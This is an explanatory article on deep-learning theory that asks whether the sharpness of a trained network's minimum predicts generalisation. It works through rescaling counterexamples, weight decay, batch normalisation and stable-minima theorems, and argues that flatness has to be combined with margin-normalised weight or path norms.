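# Does sharpness alone predict generalisation? The case for combining flatness with parameter scale

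## What do sharpness, parameter scale and generalisation mean?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier combines the pixel values of a picture with its weights over several layers and returns a score for each possible label. Its answer is the label with the highest score. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to lower the training loss, a number that is large when the answers on the training examples are wrong or only narrowly right. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a small batch of examples at each step, finds the direction in which the loss on that batch falls fastest, and moves the weights a little that way.

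Users care about performance on new data, so researchers also compute the test loss, which is the same loss on examples not used in training. The generalisation gap is the test loss minus the training loss. Some studies count mistakes instead and define the gap as test error minus training error. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the loss, while *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) uses the error. The two measures can give different results because a wrong label that wins by a wide margin adds far more to the loss than one that barely wins, yet each counts as one mistake.

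### Many solutions for the same data

Modern networks often have many more weights than training examples, so the training data don't determine what the weights should be. For example, suppose a model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has a single training example with inputs (1, 2) and target 4. Its squared loss is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 4)², which is zero everywhere on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 4. The weights (4, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 2) all fit perfectly, so the training loss gives no reason to prefer any of them, but they predict 4, 2 and 0 for a new input (1, 0).

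The same thing happens on a much larger scale in real networks. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) covers networks with smooth units, a squared loss and more weights (n) than data points (d). It proves that the weight settings with zero loss, if there are any, generically form a smooth surface of n − d dimensions. This surface is a line in the toy model, and it has 950,000 dimensions in a network with a million weights, one output and 50,000 examples.

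Where a training run stops on or near this surface depends on the starting weights, the batch size, the step size and the stopping rule. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, stress that these choices lead to different solutions, some of which generalise badly. Researchers use sharpness and weight size to try to identify the solutions that generalise well without using test data.

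### Sharpness

Sharpness is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly, and flatness is low sharpness. Suppose a model has a single weight w and its loss is L(w) = ½h(w − 3)². The minimum is at w = 3 for any positive h, and the curvature there is the second derivative, h. If h = 2, moving the weight 0.1 away from the minimum raises the loss by 0.01. If h = 200, the same move raises it by 1. The two minima have the same weight and the same loss, but the second is a hundred times as sharp.

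With more weights there are many directions in which to push. Worst-case sharpness is the largest rise in training loss over all perturbations within a given size. Expected sharpness is the average rise under random perturbations. For the one-weight loss they agree, if the largest allowed move and the standard deviation of the random noise are both 0.1. Two weights are enough to separate them. Compare a trough, with curvature 10 across and 0 along its floor, and a round bowl with curvature 6 in every direction:

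| Shape near the minimum | Worst-case sharpness (length up to 0.1) | Expected sharpness (noise of 0.1 per weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Trough (10 and 0) | ½ × 10 × 0.01 = 0.05 | ½ × (10 + 0) × 0.01 = 0.05 |
| Bowl (6 and 6) | ½ × 6 × 0.01 = 0.03 | ½ × (6 + 6) × 0.01 = 0.06 |

The trough has higher worst-case sharpness than the bowl but lower average sharpness, so a study has to state which measure it uses.

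The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along its principal directions. The trough has eigenvalues 10 and 0, and the bowl has 6 and 6. The top eigenvalue is the largest of them and the trace is their sum. At a minimum, for a small perturbation size ρ, worst-case sharpness is close to ρ²/2 times the top eigenvalue and expected sharpness is close to ρ²/2 times the trace. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) prove the corresponding formulas for adaptive sharpness, in which each weight moves in proportion to its magnitude.

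These formulas hold only while the perturbation stays small. If the loss at distance u from the minimum is u² + 100u⁴, the Hessian approximation gives a rise of u². This is accurate to within one per cent at u = 0.01, but at u = 0.5 it gives 0.25 when the true rise is 6.5. Finite-scale sharpness, which uses perturbations of a substantial fixed size, can therefore rank networks differently from the Hessian.

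The loss in the two-weight model above has this trough shape at every point on its line of solutions. Cooper found the same pattern in general: at a typical zero-loss solution, the Hessian has d positive eigenvalues and n − d that are zero. But flatness can't help choose a solution in the toy model, because (4, 0), (2, 1) and (0, 2) are equally sharp. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) point out in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that this is true of linear models generally, because their Hessian is the same at every perfect fit. Flatness becomes a candidate explanation for generalisation only in networks with several layers, where the curvature can vary from one solution to another.

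### Parameter scale and margin

The weight norm is the length of the weight vector, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. It is 4 for the solution (4, 0), about 2.24 for (2, 1) and 2 for (0, 2), so these equally flat solutions differ in size. Parameter scale means how large the weights are, measured by this norm or a related one.

A weight norm is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the network's outputs. The margin on an example is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. If a picture of a cat scores 7 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "horse", the margin is 3. A negative margin means the network has misclassified the example. Doubling the final layer's weights and offsets doubles every score and margin and increases the weight norm, but doesn't change any of the network's answers. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore compare norms only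 after dividing by the margin. For a whole network, they use the fifth percentile of the margins on the training examples, so that a few unusual examples don't determine the result, while Jiang and colleagues use the tenth percentile.

### Scoring a measure against the gap

A complexity measure is a number computed from a trained network and meant to be larger when the network generalises worse. The Hessian trace and the weight norm are two candidates. Jiang and colleagues allow such a measure to depend on the network, the optimiser and the training data, but not on held-out data, which could be used to measure generalisation directly.

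To score a measure, researchers train a collection of networks and ask whether it puts them in the same order as their generalisation gaps. The usual statistic is Kendall's rank correlation, written τ. Here are four invented models:

| Model | Sharpness | Gap (error, in percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 9 |
| D | 4 | 12 |

Four models make six pairs. In five of them, the sharper model also has the larger gap. In the sixth, B is sharper than C but has the smaller gap. Kendall's τ is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. Here it is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. It ranges from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical orders, and is around zero when the two orders are unrelated. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs agree. τ depends only on order, so changing D's sharpness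 from 4 to 4,000 would not affect it.

A measure can have a respectable τ and still explain almost nothing. Jiang and colleagues imagined one that ranks networks correctly by their number of layers and otherwise at random, and it would reach a τ of 0.362 on their collection. They therefore also compute τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one training setting, such as batch size, and average the results over all the settings. This "granulated" coefficient is only 0.11 for the imagined measure.

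### Where the flatness idea came from

The case for flat minima began with *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, a conference paper that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber followed with the journal article *Flat Minima* (1997). The paper starts from the minimum description length principle, which favours models that take few bits to write down. Weights at a sharp minimum need many accurate digits, because a small rounding error ruins the fit, whereas rough values are enough at a flat minimum. A network at a flat minimum therefore has a shorter description and is in that sense simpler, and simpler models should overfit less.

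They made this precise by drawing a box around a solution in weight space, within which all the weights can vary at once while the training error stays below a set tolerance. If weight i can move by Δᵢ either way, they counted −log Δᵢ bits for it and added these up over all the weights. In base 2, a weight that can move by ±0.5 adds 1 bit, and a weight that can move by only ±0.001 adds about 10. Their algorithm minimised the training error plus a multiple of this total.

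In one test they trained ten pairs of small networks on 200 noisy points, in a task where no method can get below 9.27% error. Ordinary training ended between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above that limit, and flat-minimum search ended at most 0.25 above it. The difference is clear, but the test compares only two training methods on a toy task. A penalty can also improve training even if the penalised quantity does not reliably rank finished networks, a distinction that Cheng and colleagues draw explicitly.

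Parameter scale is also implicit in this argument. Writing down a number between −R and R to within ±Δ takes about log₂(R/Δ) bits, which depends on both the range and the tolerance, but the box count includes only the tolerance. In the noisy-points test, the flat solutions kept a single active hidden unit, whose incoming weight was 30 or −30, the largest value in the network.

The idea returned to prominence two decades later through a practical problem. Large batches make it easier to spread training over many processors, but practitioners had noticed that the resulting networks did worse on test data. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, trained six networks on image and speech data, each with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of a tenth of the training set. They used the same optimiser, ADAM, for both, ran everything five times,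 and let training continue until the loss stopped improving. (Their "generalization gap" is the drop in test accuracy from small to large batches, a different quantity from the one defined above.)

"On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning: Generalization Gap and Sharp Minima" measured a form of worst-case sharpness. Each weight w could move by up to ε(|w| + 1), with ε set to 0.001 in the main comparison, and a search then looked for the highest training loss within those limits. The sharpness score is the rise in loss divided by one plus the original loss, times 100. For a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, switching from small to large batches raised sharpness from 8.68 to 925.32 and lowered test accuracy from 89.24% to 87.26%.

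Large batches gave sharper minima and lower test accuracy in all six networks, but a larger increase in sharpness did not always come with a larger loss of accuracy. A simple network on handwritten digits became about 170 times sharper and lost 0.2 points of accuracy, while a deep network on CIFAR-100, a set of images in a hundred classes, became about 33 times sharper and lost more than 5 points. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), summarising these findings, notes that the small-batch weights also ended up farther from their starting point. Batch size therefore affected both how far the weights travelled and how flat the solution was.

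Keskar and colleagues suggested that the noise of small batches knocks the weights out of sharp minima and lets them settle in flat ones. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) describes flatness as still among the most common explanations for generalisation, but treats it as unsettled whether SGD has any built-in preference for flat solutions. However, in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) found that standard aids to generalisation, such as data augmentation, often produced sharper minima together with better test performance.

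### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang and colleagues replaced the label of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with one drawn at random, then trained standard networks on them without changing any training settings. Random labels have no connection with the pictures, so a network can fit them only by memorising.

On CIFAR-10, a small version of the Inception network, with 1,649,402 weights, reached 100% training accuracy on both the true labels and the random ones. Test accuracy was 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, about what guessing among ten classes would give. The generalisation gap therefore grew from about 14 percentage points to about 90. On ImageNet, with more than a million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger network still fitted 95.20% of the random labels. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, test error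 rose steadily with their share.

They also proved that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can memorise any labels for n examples with d inputs each. For their CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that comes to 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception network has.

Any measure that depends only on the architecture, such as the number of weights, has the same value for a network that learned from true labels and for one of the same architecture that memorised random labels. Neyshabur and colleagues require, among other things, that a useful complexity measure be lower for the network trained on true labels. Failing this test is stronger evidence against a measure than passing it is in the measure's favour. Jiang and colleagues warn that random labels change the dataset artificially, and a measure that separates learning from memorising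 may still rank ordinarily trained networks poorly.

Sharpness and weight norm both depend on the trained weights, so either could in principle predict generalisation. Sharpness alone is in doubt because a perturbation has no natural size. A shift of 0.1 is half of a weight of 0.2 but only 0.5% of a weight of 20, and many networks can be rescaled so that small weights become large without changing any output. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that sharpness must be balanced against the norm. However, when Jiang and colleagues tried measures that combine the two in a single formula, removing the norm made little difference to the correlation with generalisation. The question is whether low sharpness is enough to identify the networks that generalise, or whether the scale of the weights must be considered too.

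## Why can sharpness alone not settle how well a network generalises?

A network can usually compute the same function with many different weight settings, some far sharper than others. These settings all give the same predictions, so they generalise equally well despite their different sharpness.

### Rescaling a ReLU network

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 therefore multiplies its output by 10. This means that multiplying one layer's weights and offsets by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the network's output the same for every input. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this rescaling in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* to challenge the claim that flat minima generalise better.

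The smallest case has two weights, a and b, and predicts f(x) = abx. (A ReLU between them changes nothing as long as a and x are positive.) With one training example, input 1 and target 1, the loss is ½(ab − 1)². It is zero wherever ab = 1, so (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both fit perfectly and give the same function, f(x) = x. The second derivative of the loss is b² with respect to a and a² with respect to b, so the Hessian trace at any such minimum is a² + b².

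| | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Function | f(x) = x | f(x) = x |
| Hessian trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Worst-case sharpness (length up to 0.1) | 0.011 | 0.50 |

At (10, 0.1), changing b by 0.1 either doubles it or reduces it to zero, which changes the prediction from 1 to 2 or to 0. Both points give the same function, so their generalisation gap is the same on any test data.

Larger networks behave in the same way. If one layer's weights grow by a factor of α and the next layer's shrink by the same factor, the second derivatives within the first layer fall by a factor of α² and those within the next layer rise by α². Dinh and colleagues prove that, at any minimum where the Hessian is not zero, some α raises the top eigenvalue above any chosen value. Measures that disregard a few large eigenvalues have the same problem, because rescaling a deep network can make many eigenvalues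 large at once. Rescaling also affects worst-case sharpness, because if a layer shrinks until its norm equals the size of the permitted perturbation, the perturbation can set all of the layer's weights to zero.

The measure closest to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's original idea is the volume of the connected region around a minimum in which the loss stays low. Dinh and colleagues prove that this volume is infinite at every minimum of a ReLU network, so it can't rank minima. In the two-weight model, the region is a strip along the curve ab = 1, which thins too slowly as a grows for its area to be finite.

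For any two networks that fit the data, then, someone can rescale the better one until it is the sharper one. Making the worse one flat is harder because, as Qiao and Wang (2025) point out in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, rescaling can't take a network below the sharpness of its balanced version. In the two-weight model, a² + b² is never less than 2ab, which is 2 at every minimum. The rescaling argument therefore proves that sharp minima can generalise, but leaves open whether flat ones can fail. It also suggests using adaptive sharpness, which has the same value at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

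### When larger weights lower the sharpness

In the two-weight model the trace equals the squared weight norm, so the rescaling raises sharpness and size together. In a classifier, however, larger weights can lower sharpness. For two labels and the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin, the second derivative with respect to m is e⁻ᵐ/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)². This is about 0.105 at a margin of 2 and 0.000045 at a margin of 10. If the margin is a weight w times an input of 1, these are also the curvatures at w = 2 and w = 10. Increasing the weight fivefold therefore cuts the curvature by a factor of about 2,300, but accuracy does not change because the classifier has the right answer at both settings.

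An extra layer multiplies the curvature by a factor that grows with the weights, but too slowly to stop the curvature from falling as the margin grows. If the margin is m = ab, with a = b, the Hessian trace is 2m times the curvature above, and it falls from 0.42 at a margin of 2 to 0.0009 at a margin of 10. *Flatness is a False Friend* (Granziol, 2020) extends this reasoning to deeper networks trained with the cross-entropy loss, the usual generalisation of the logistic loss to many labels. The curvature is then roughly a polynomial in the weights times an exponential that shrinks as the margins grow. The exponential eventually shrinks faster than the polynomial grows, so the curvature falls.

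This gives a prediction that is easy to check. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights during training, usually helps generalisation, but it keeps the weights small and so should make the final network sharper. Granziol trained a linear classifier on the MNIST handwritten digits with three strengths of weight decay:

| Weight decay | Top Hessian eigenvalue | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
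| 0 | 12.26 | 93.48% |
| 0.0001 | 14.17 | 94.00% |
| 0.0005 | 15.84 | 94.08% |

The differences in accuracy are small (the last step is a difference of four images out of 5,000), but deep networks gave a clearer result. A 164-layer network on CIFAR-100 reached 77.36% validation accuracy with weight decay and 73.12% without it. Both versions fitted the training set almost perfectly, so the generalisation gap in error was about 22.5 percentage points with weight decay and 26.9 without. Yet the version with weight decay was about 60 times as sharp, measured by the Frobenius norm of the Hessian (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), even though neither version had been rescaled after training.

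### Batch normalisation

Under ReLU rescaling, the balanced version sets a lower limit on sharpness, but batch normalisation removes that limit. Batch normalisation takes the values arriving at a unit over a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If the unit's incoming weights become ten times larger, the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation do too, so the change cancels out. The loss is therefore the same at w and at 10w, without any compensating change in another layer.

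Multiplying the weights w of a normalised layer by a positive constant changes the network's sharpness but not its outputs. A move of 1 away from 10w has the same effect as a move of 0.1 away from w, so the curvature at 10w is a hundred times lower. In general, multiplying the weights by c divides the curvature by c². Larger weights in the normalised layers can therefore make a network as flat as one likes. Dinh and colleagues derive this for weight normalisation, a simpler technique that divides each unit's weight vector by its length, and expect much the same of batch normalisation.

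Measured sharpness also depends on whether batch normalisation uses the mean and standard deviation of the current batch, as it does during training, or stored averages, as it does afterwards. For a wide 28-layer network on CIFAR-100, Granziol found that weight decay raised the top eigenvalue almost 30-fold when measured with batch statistics and nearly 1,000-fold with stored averages.

### Does training reach the rescaled minima?

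Defenders of flatness reply that nobody rescales a network's layers by large factors after training it. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) calls such counterexamples "pathological" and points to a strong correlation between sharpness and test error in practice. Granziol, though a critic of flatness, accepts part of this argument, noting that rescaling distorts the gradient as badly as the Hessian, yet gradient-based training works well because the parameterisation stays fixed throughout.

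Gradient descent is unstable at very sharp minima. If the loss is ½hw², a step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηh, so w moves towards the minimum only if h is below 2/η. With many weights, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian must stay below the same limit, which is 20 for a step size of 0.1. The minimum at (1, 1) has a top eigenvalue of 2, so it is stable. At (10, 0.1) the top eigenvalue is about 100, and any small displacement in the sharpest direction would grow ninefold at each step. Within the limit, however, training doesn't necessarily balance the weights. Very small steps change a² and b² by equal amounts, so a² − b² keeps its starting value. A run that starts unbalanced can therefore finish at (4, 0.25), where the trace is about 16, and stay there.

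Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021) tested the reply directly in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*. They trained a small ReLU network on 500 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The network classified every training image correctly after 140 passes through the data. They kept training it and, after 639 passes, applied a rescaling with α = 5.9. Sharpness rose steeply, then quickly fell back as SGD continued, and the network returned to almost the same classifications as before. Ordinary training evidently moves a network out of such extreme settings quickly.

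The same run also provides evidence against relying on sharpness. Between the 140th pass and the rescaling, the network's answers did not change on any training or test image, but its loss and sharpness kept falling, as in the logistic example. Sharpness therefore depends on how long the training lasted. Comparisons between networks at the same stage of training may still be valid, and Zhang, Reid and colleagues found that longer training made little difference to how well sharpness tracked test accuracy.

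The relationship between flatness and test accuracy depended on the optimiser. The networks all fitted the same training images, but different numbers of wrongly labelled images were mixed in to vary the networks' quality. With plain SGD, flatter networks tended to have higher test accuracy, though with a lot of scatter. With Adam, or with Entropy-SGD, a method that deliberately seeks flat regions, the relationship no longer held in the small network. Adam weakened it less in a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10.

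The reply answers the objection about extreme rescaling, but not the wider objection. Everyday choices of weight decay, training time and optimiser can each change sharpness greatly without a matching change in generalisation. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (Qi, 2026) still lists the dependence on parameterisation as a critical limitation of the flat-minima explanation.

### Do the flattest networks generalise?

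Even if sharp networks can generalise, flatness might still be enough to guarantee generalisation. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, asked whether the flattest networks that fit the training data always generalise. This question avoids the rescaling problem, because a network made sharper by rescaling is never among the flattest.

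Their task has inputs of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. They used two-layer ReLU networks, the squared loss and the Hessian trace. For the experiments, with d = 30 and 100 training examples, they used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced as a training procedure that lowers the loss and its sharpness together. The results depended on small details of the network:

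| Two-layer ReLU network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did the SAM solution generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No offsets | Yes | Yes |
| Offsets and simplified batch normalisation | Yes, under a strict condition on the training set | Yes |
| Offsets in the first layer | No | No |
| Offsets and simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

Without offsets, each hidden unit is on for about half of all possible inputs, so large weights increase the curvature at many training examples. Wen and colleagues prove that the flattest solutions must therefore have a small sum, over all hidden units, of the length of the unit's incoming weights times the size of its outgoing weight. This sum is a measure of parameter scale, and flatness works here because keeping the sum small limits how complicated the function can be. With enough examples (somewhat more than d), the test loss is at most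 of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors.

An offset lets a unit switch on for a single example and stay off for all the others, so a network can memorise its training set with one hidden unit per example. Such a network outputs zero, which counts as a mistake, for every example it has not seen. With 30 inputs there are about a billion possible examples, and the network is right only on the 100 it was trained on. Yet no network that fits the data is flatter. Wen and colleagues also construct a network with four active units that is exactly as flat and gets every possible example right.

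The two networks are equally sharp because, at a perfect fit, the Hessian trace depends only on how the outputs on the training examples respond to changes in the weights. In both networks, each training example switches on exactly one unit, with the same activation and the same size of outgoing weight. The networks differ in the length of the unit's incoming weights, which doesn't enter the calculation. A memorising unit needs large incoming weights, and a large offset that nearly cancels them, to respond to one input and not to its neighbours. The weight norm therefore distinguishes the two networks, although their sharpness is equal. For d = 30 and 100 examples, the construction gives the four-unit network a weight norm of about 8 and the memorising network one of about 337, even when the memorising units' weights are as small as they can be without the units responding to other inputs.

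In the experiments with offsets, SAM reached a much flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay, but its test performance was much worse and began to deteriorate after 4,000 passes. With layer normalisation, which here divides the hidden activations by their length, some solutions that memorise are also as flat as ones that generalise, but SAM found one that generalised almost perfectly. It did so again when Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer's norm at 10 so that SAM could not lower the sharpness just by increasing the weights. Something in the algorithm besides low sharpness must have led it to the better solution, so SAM's success is weak evidence that flatness alone is enough.

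### Guarantees for stable minima

The memorising network is one flat solution on an artificial task, but a series of theorems covers all stable minima of two-layer ReLU networks of any width. A stable minimum is a network flat enough for gradient descent with step size η to settle at, meaning that its top Hessian eigenvalue is at most 2/η.

*Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the most favourable result for flatness. It assumes a single input, bounded outputs and the squared loss. The network's function is then a chain of straight segments, and the paper adds up the size of each change in slope, giving most weight to changes in the middle of the data and very little to those near the ends. It proves that this total is at most half the top eigenvalue, minus a half, plus a term that vanishes when the training loss is zero. At a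 step size of 0.1, a stable network that fits the data perfectly has a total of at most 9.5.

A limit on bending makes it hard to fit noise. If n inputs are evenly spaced and their labels are noise, a function through all the points must rise or fall by a fixed amount over distances of about 1/n. Its slopes are of order n and change about n times, so the total bending is of order n². The top eigenvalue must then also be of order n², and gradient descent can't settle there unless its step size is of order 1/n² or smaller. Qiao and colleagues also prove that the generalisation gap of every stable network shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/5), up to logarithmic factors. The weight norm doesn't appear in this bound, so flatness is enough in this setting. The guarantee covers only the interior of the data, such as the middle two-thirds of the range when the inputs are uniform, because the limit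 on bending is weak near the ends.

That weakness becomes serious with more inputs. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the squared loss but considers d inputs spread uniformly over a ball. The generalisation gap of stable networks still goes to zero, but in the worst case it shrinks no faster than n^(−2/(d+1)). With ten inputs, cutting the gap to a tenth at this rate takes more than 300,000 times as much data. For networks with small weights, the gap shrinks at about n^(−1/4) whatever the number of inputs, so the same improvement takes about 10,000 times as much data.

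The cause is similar to that in the memorising network. A unit that is active only near the edge of the ball responds to few examples, so it can have large weights and barely affect the curvature. If its boundary lies halfway from the centre to the edge, the flatness condition counts its weights at roughly (1/2)^(d+2) of their size, where d is the number of inputs. That is 1/8 with one input and less than 1/4000 with ten. A ball in many dimensions also has room for a huge number of such units pointing in different directions.

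Liang and colleagues saw this happen in training. They fitted a network of 2,048 hidden units to 512 noisy examples of a linear function with ten inputs. With a large step size of 0.9 and no weight decay, gradient descent reached a flat solution in which each unit was active for at most 10% of the data but still had large weights. Its mean squared error was 1.105, about the variance of the noise. With weight decay and a step size of 0.01, the units stayed active, the weights stayed small and the error was 0.055. The two runs differ in both step size and weight decay, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either. The theorem also assumes uniform inputs, and real images are far from uniform.

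In classification, a flat solution can generalise badly even when the network has only one input variable. Qiao and Wang replace the squared loss with the logistic loss and prove that, for any labels on n evenly spaced points, some network gives every training example a margin of γ and has a top eigenvalue of at most about n²γe^(−γ). With 100 points, this expression is about 4.5 at a margin of 10 and 0.0004 at a margin of 20. A network can therefore fit pure noise perfectly and still be as flat as one likes. In their experiments, gradient descent with a fixed step size did not end up at such solutions, especially with more data, and flatness alone cannot explain why.

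Qiao and Wang then prove a bound that depends on the size of the weights. For networks with bounded outputs, the generalisation gap is at most of order (weight norm/n)^(2/5), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples. The gap therefore vanishes as n grows if the norm grows more slowly than n. A network that fits noisy labels with a margin of γ needs a norm of at least order n√γ, so the bound does not guarantee that its gap shrinks.

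The last result uses both flatness and the norm to bound the excess loss, which is how much worse a network does on new labels than the best possible predictor. It assumes that the network fits the training data at least as well as that predictor. If the norm grows like √n, where n is the number of training examples, the bound from the norm alone shrinks like n^(−1/5). For networks that are also flat, the bound shrinks like n^(−2/5), which is close to the best possible rate, at least in the part of the input range where the labels are uncertain. With a hundred times as much data, the first bound falls to about 40% of its original value and the second to about 16%.

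## Why is the size of the weights not enough either?

The weight norm can change while the network's answers stay the same, which is also the main weakness of sharpness. So the norm is not enough on its own, even though it distinguishes the two equally flat networks that Wen and colleagues constructed, one of which generalises while the other memorises.

### Why a norm needs a margin

Dividing every weight in a three-layer ReLU network without bias terms by ten divides its scores by a thousand. In general, as Lyu and Li (2019) explain in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, multiplying all the weights of an L-layer network of this kind by a positive number c multiplies its outputs by c^L. The predicted classes stay the same, so we can make the norm of the weights as small as we like without changing the test error.

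Training with the cross-entropy loss instead increases the norm. The loss approaches zero only as the margins grow without limit, so once a network classifies every training example correctly, larger weights lower the loss further. Lyu and Li prove that the weight norm then grows like (log t)^(1/L), where t is the training time. For a two-layer network, going from a thousand steps to a million doubles log t and multiplies the norm by about 1.4. The growth is slow but never stops, so Neyshabur and colleagues argue that the final norm mostly reflects how long training ran.

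Dividing by the margin removes the effect of scale. Here are three invented two-layer networks:

| Network | Weight norm | Margin | Norm² / margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| A with all weights tripled | 30 | 45 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 5 | 80 |

The tripled copy of A looks worse than B by the plain norm, even though the copy gives the same answers as A. With the squared norm, the ratio is 20 for both versions of A and 80 for B. The norm's power must match the number of layers. Without the square, the ratio would be 2 for A and 0.67 for its copy.

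The ratio can still change late in training, because the weights change direction as well as length. Lyu and Li study its inverse, the normalised margin, and prove that it tends to rise after the network has fitted the data. On MNIST, a convolutional network trained with a constant step size reached a normalised margin of about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes. With a step size that increased as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012. Two networks can therefore differ in this ratio only because one trained for longer or with a different schedule.

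### Norms that survive rescaling

Even after division by the margin, the weight norm changes if one layer's weights grow tenfold and the next layer's shrink tenfold. Measuring each layer separately and multiplying the results solves this problem, because the two changes cancel. The usual measure of a layer is its Frobenius norm, the weight norm of that layer alone. An alternative is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen an input vector. A layer that copies 100 inputs to 100 units has a Frobenius norm of 10 and a spectral norm of 1.

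The path norm is computed over the whole network, using the product of the weights along each path from an input to an output. The ℓ1 path norm is the sum of the absolute values of these products, and the ℓ2 path norm is the square root of the sum of their squares.

One example is a network with one input, two hidden units and one output, in which all four weights are 1. Each layer's Frobenius and spectral norms are equal because its weights form a single row or column.

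| Change to the network | Weight norm | Product of layer norms | ℓ1 path norm | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | Original |
| First layer × 10, second layer ÷ 10 | 14.1 | 2 | 2 | Same |
| One unit's incoming weight × 10, outgoing weight ÷ 10 | 10.1 | 10.1 | 2 | Same |
| All weights doubled | 4 | 8 | 8 | Four times larger |

Rescaling whole layers changes neither the product nor the path norm, but only the path norm is also unaffected by rescaling single units. Doubling all the weights does change both, but by the same factor as the output, so dividing them by the margin cancels the change.

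A product of layer norms can also be large when the network always outputs zero. This happens when a network has two hidden units, and the first layer feeds only one while the second layer takes input only from the other. The path norm is then zero, but the product can be any size. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, prove that the path norm never exceeds the matching product of layer norms. They also extend the path norm to networks with offsets, pooling and connections that skip layers. For an 18-layer network trained on ImageNet, the resulting generalisation bound was about 30 orders of magnitude too large.

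The path norm also varies with minor training choices, which is a more serious problem than an overly large bound, since such a bound can still rank networks correctly. In *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, Zhang and Louis (2025) trained a 50-layer network on growing subsets of Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. With SGD, the path norm started near 100,000 and fell as the training set grew. With the Adam optimiser and the same step size, it was around 0.1 and followed no steady trend. Cutting Adam's step size tenfold brought it back above 100,000, and it then fell by four orders of magnitude as the training set grew. Dividing by the margin did not remove these reversals, although the test error barely changed. Zhang and Louis accept that a measure should respond when a different optimiser produces a better or worse network, but they object to large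 changes in the measure without a matching change in performance.

Batch normalisation is a further difficulty because the weights of a normalised layer can grow without affecting the output. Zhang and Louis prove that two training schedules can produce the same function at every step while the weights in one become orders of magnitude larger. Neyshabur and colleagues deal with this by converting each batch-normalised network into an equivalent network without batch normalisation before computing any norm.

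### Wider networks

Neyshabur and colleagues next tested whether these corrected norms explain why larger networks often generalise better. They trained two-layer ReLU networks with different numbers of hidden units on MNIST, using SGD without weight decay, dropout or batch normalisation. Where a network could fit the data, they continued training until the cross-entropy loss was below 0.0001. A network with 32 hidden units could classify all the training images correctly, yet wider networks had lower test error. Since their training error was also zero, the generalisation gap in error fell with width, and a good complexity measure should have fallen too.

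All the norm measures, divided by the margin, fell up to 128 hidden units. Beyond that, the ℓ1 path norm and the product of Frobenius norms rose while the test error kept falling. Beyond 512 units, the spectral norm also rose somewhat. The ℓ2 path norm followed the test error better, but the bound that justifies using it also includes the number of hidden units as a factor. Going from 128 units to 1,024 multiplies that factor by eight, and the path norm fell too little to make up for it.

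Neyshabur and colleagues also plotted each network's expected sharpness against a weighted norm at many noise levels. This joint measure improved as width increased to 128 units, but it did not explain why wider networks performed better. The experiment therefore shows a limit of the norm but does not show that adding sharpness overcomes it. It also compares networks of different sizes, so the norm could still be informative among networks of the same width.

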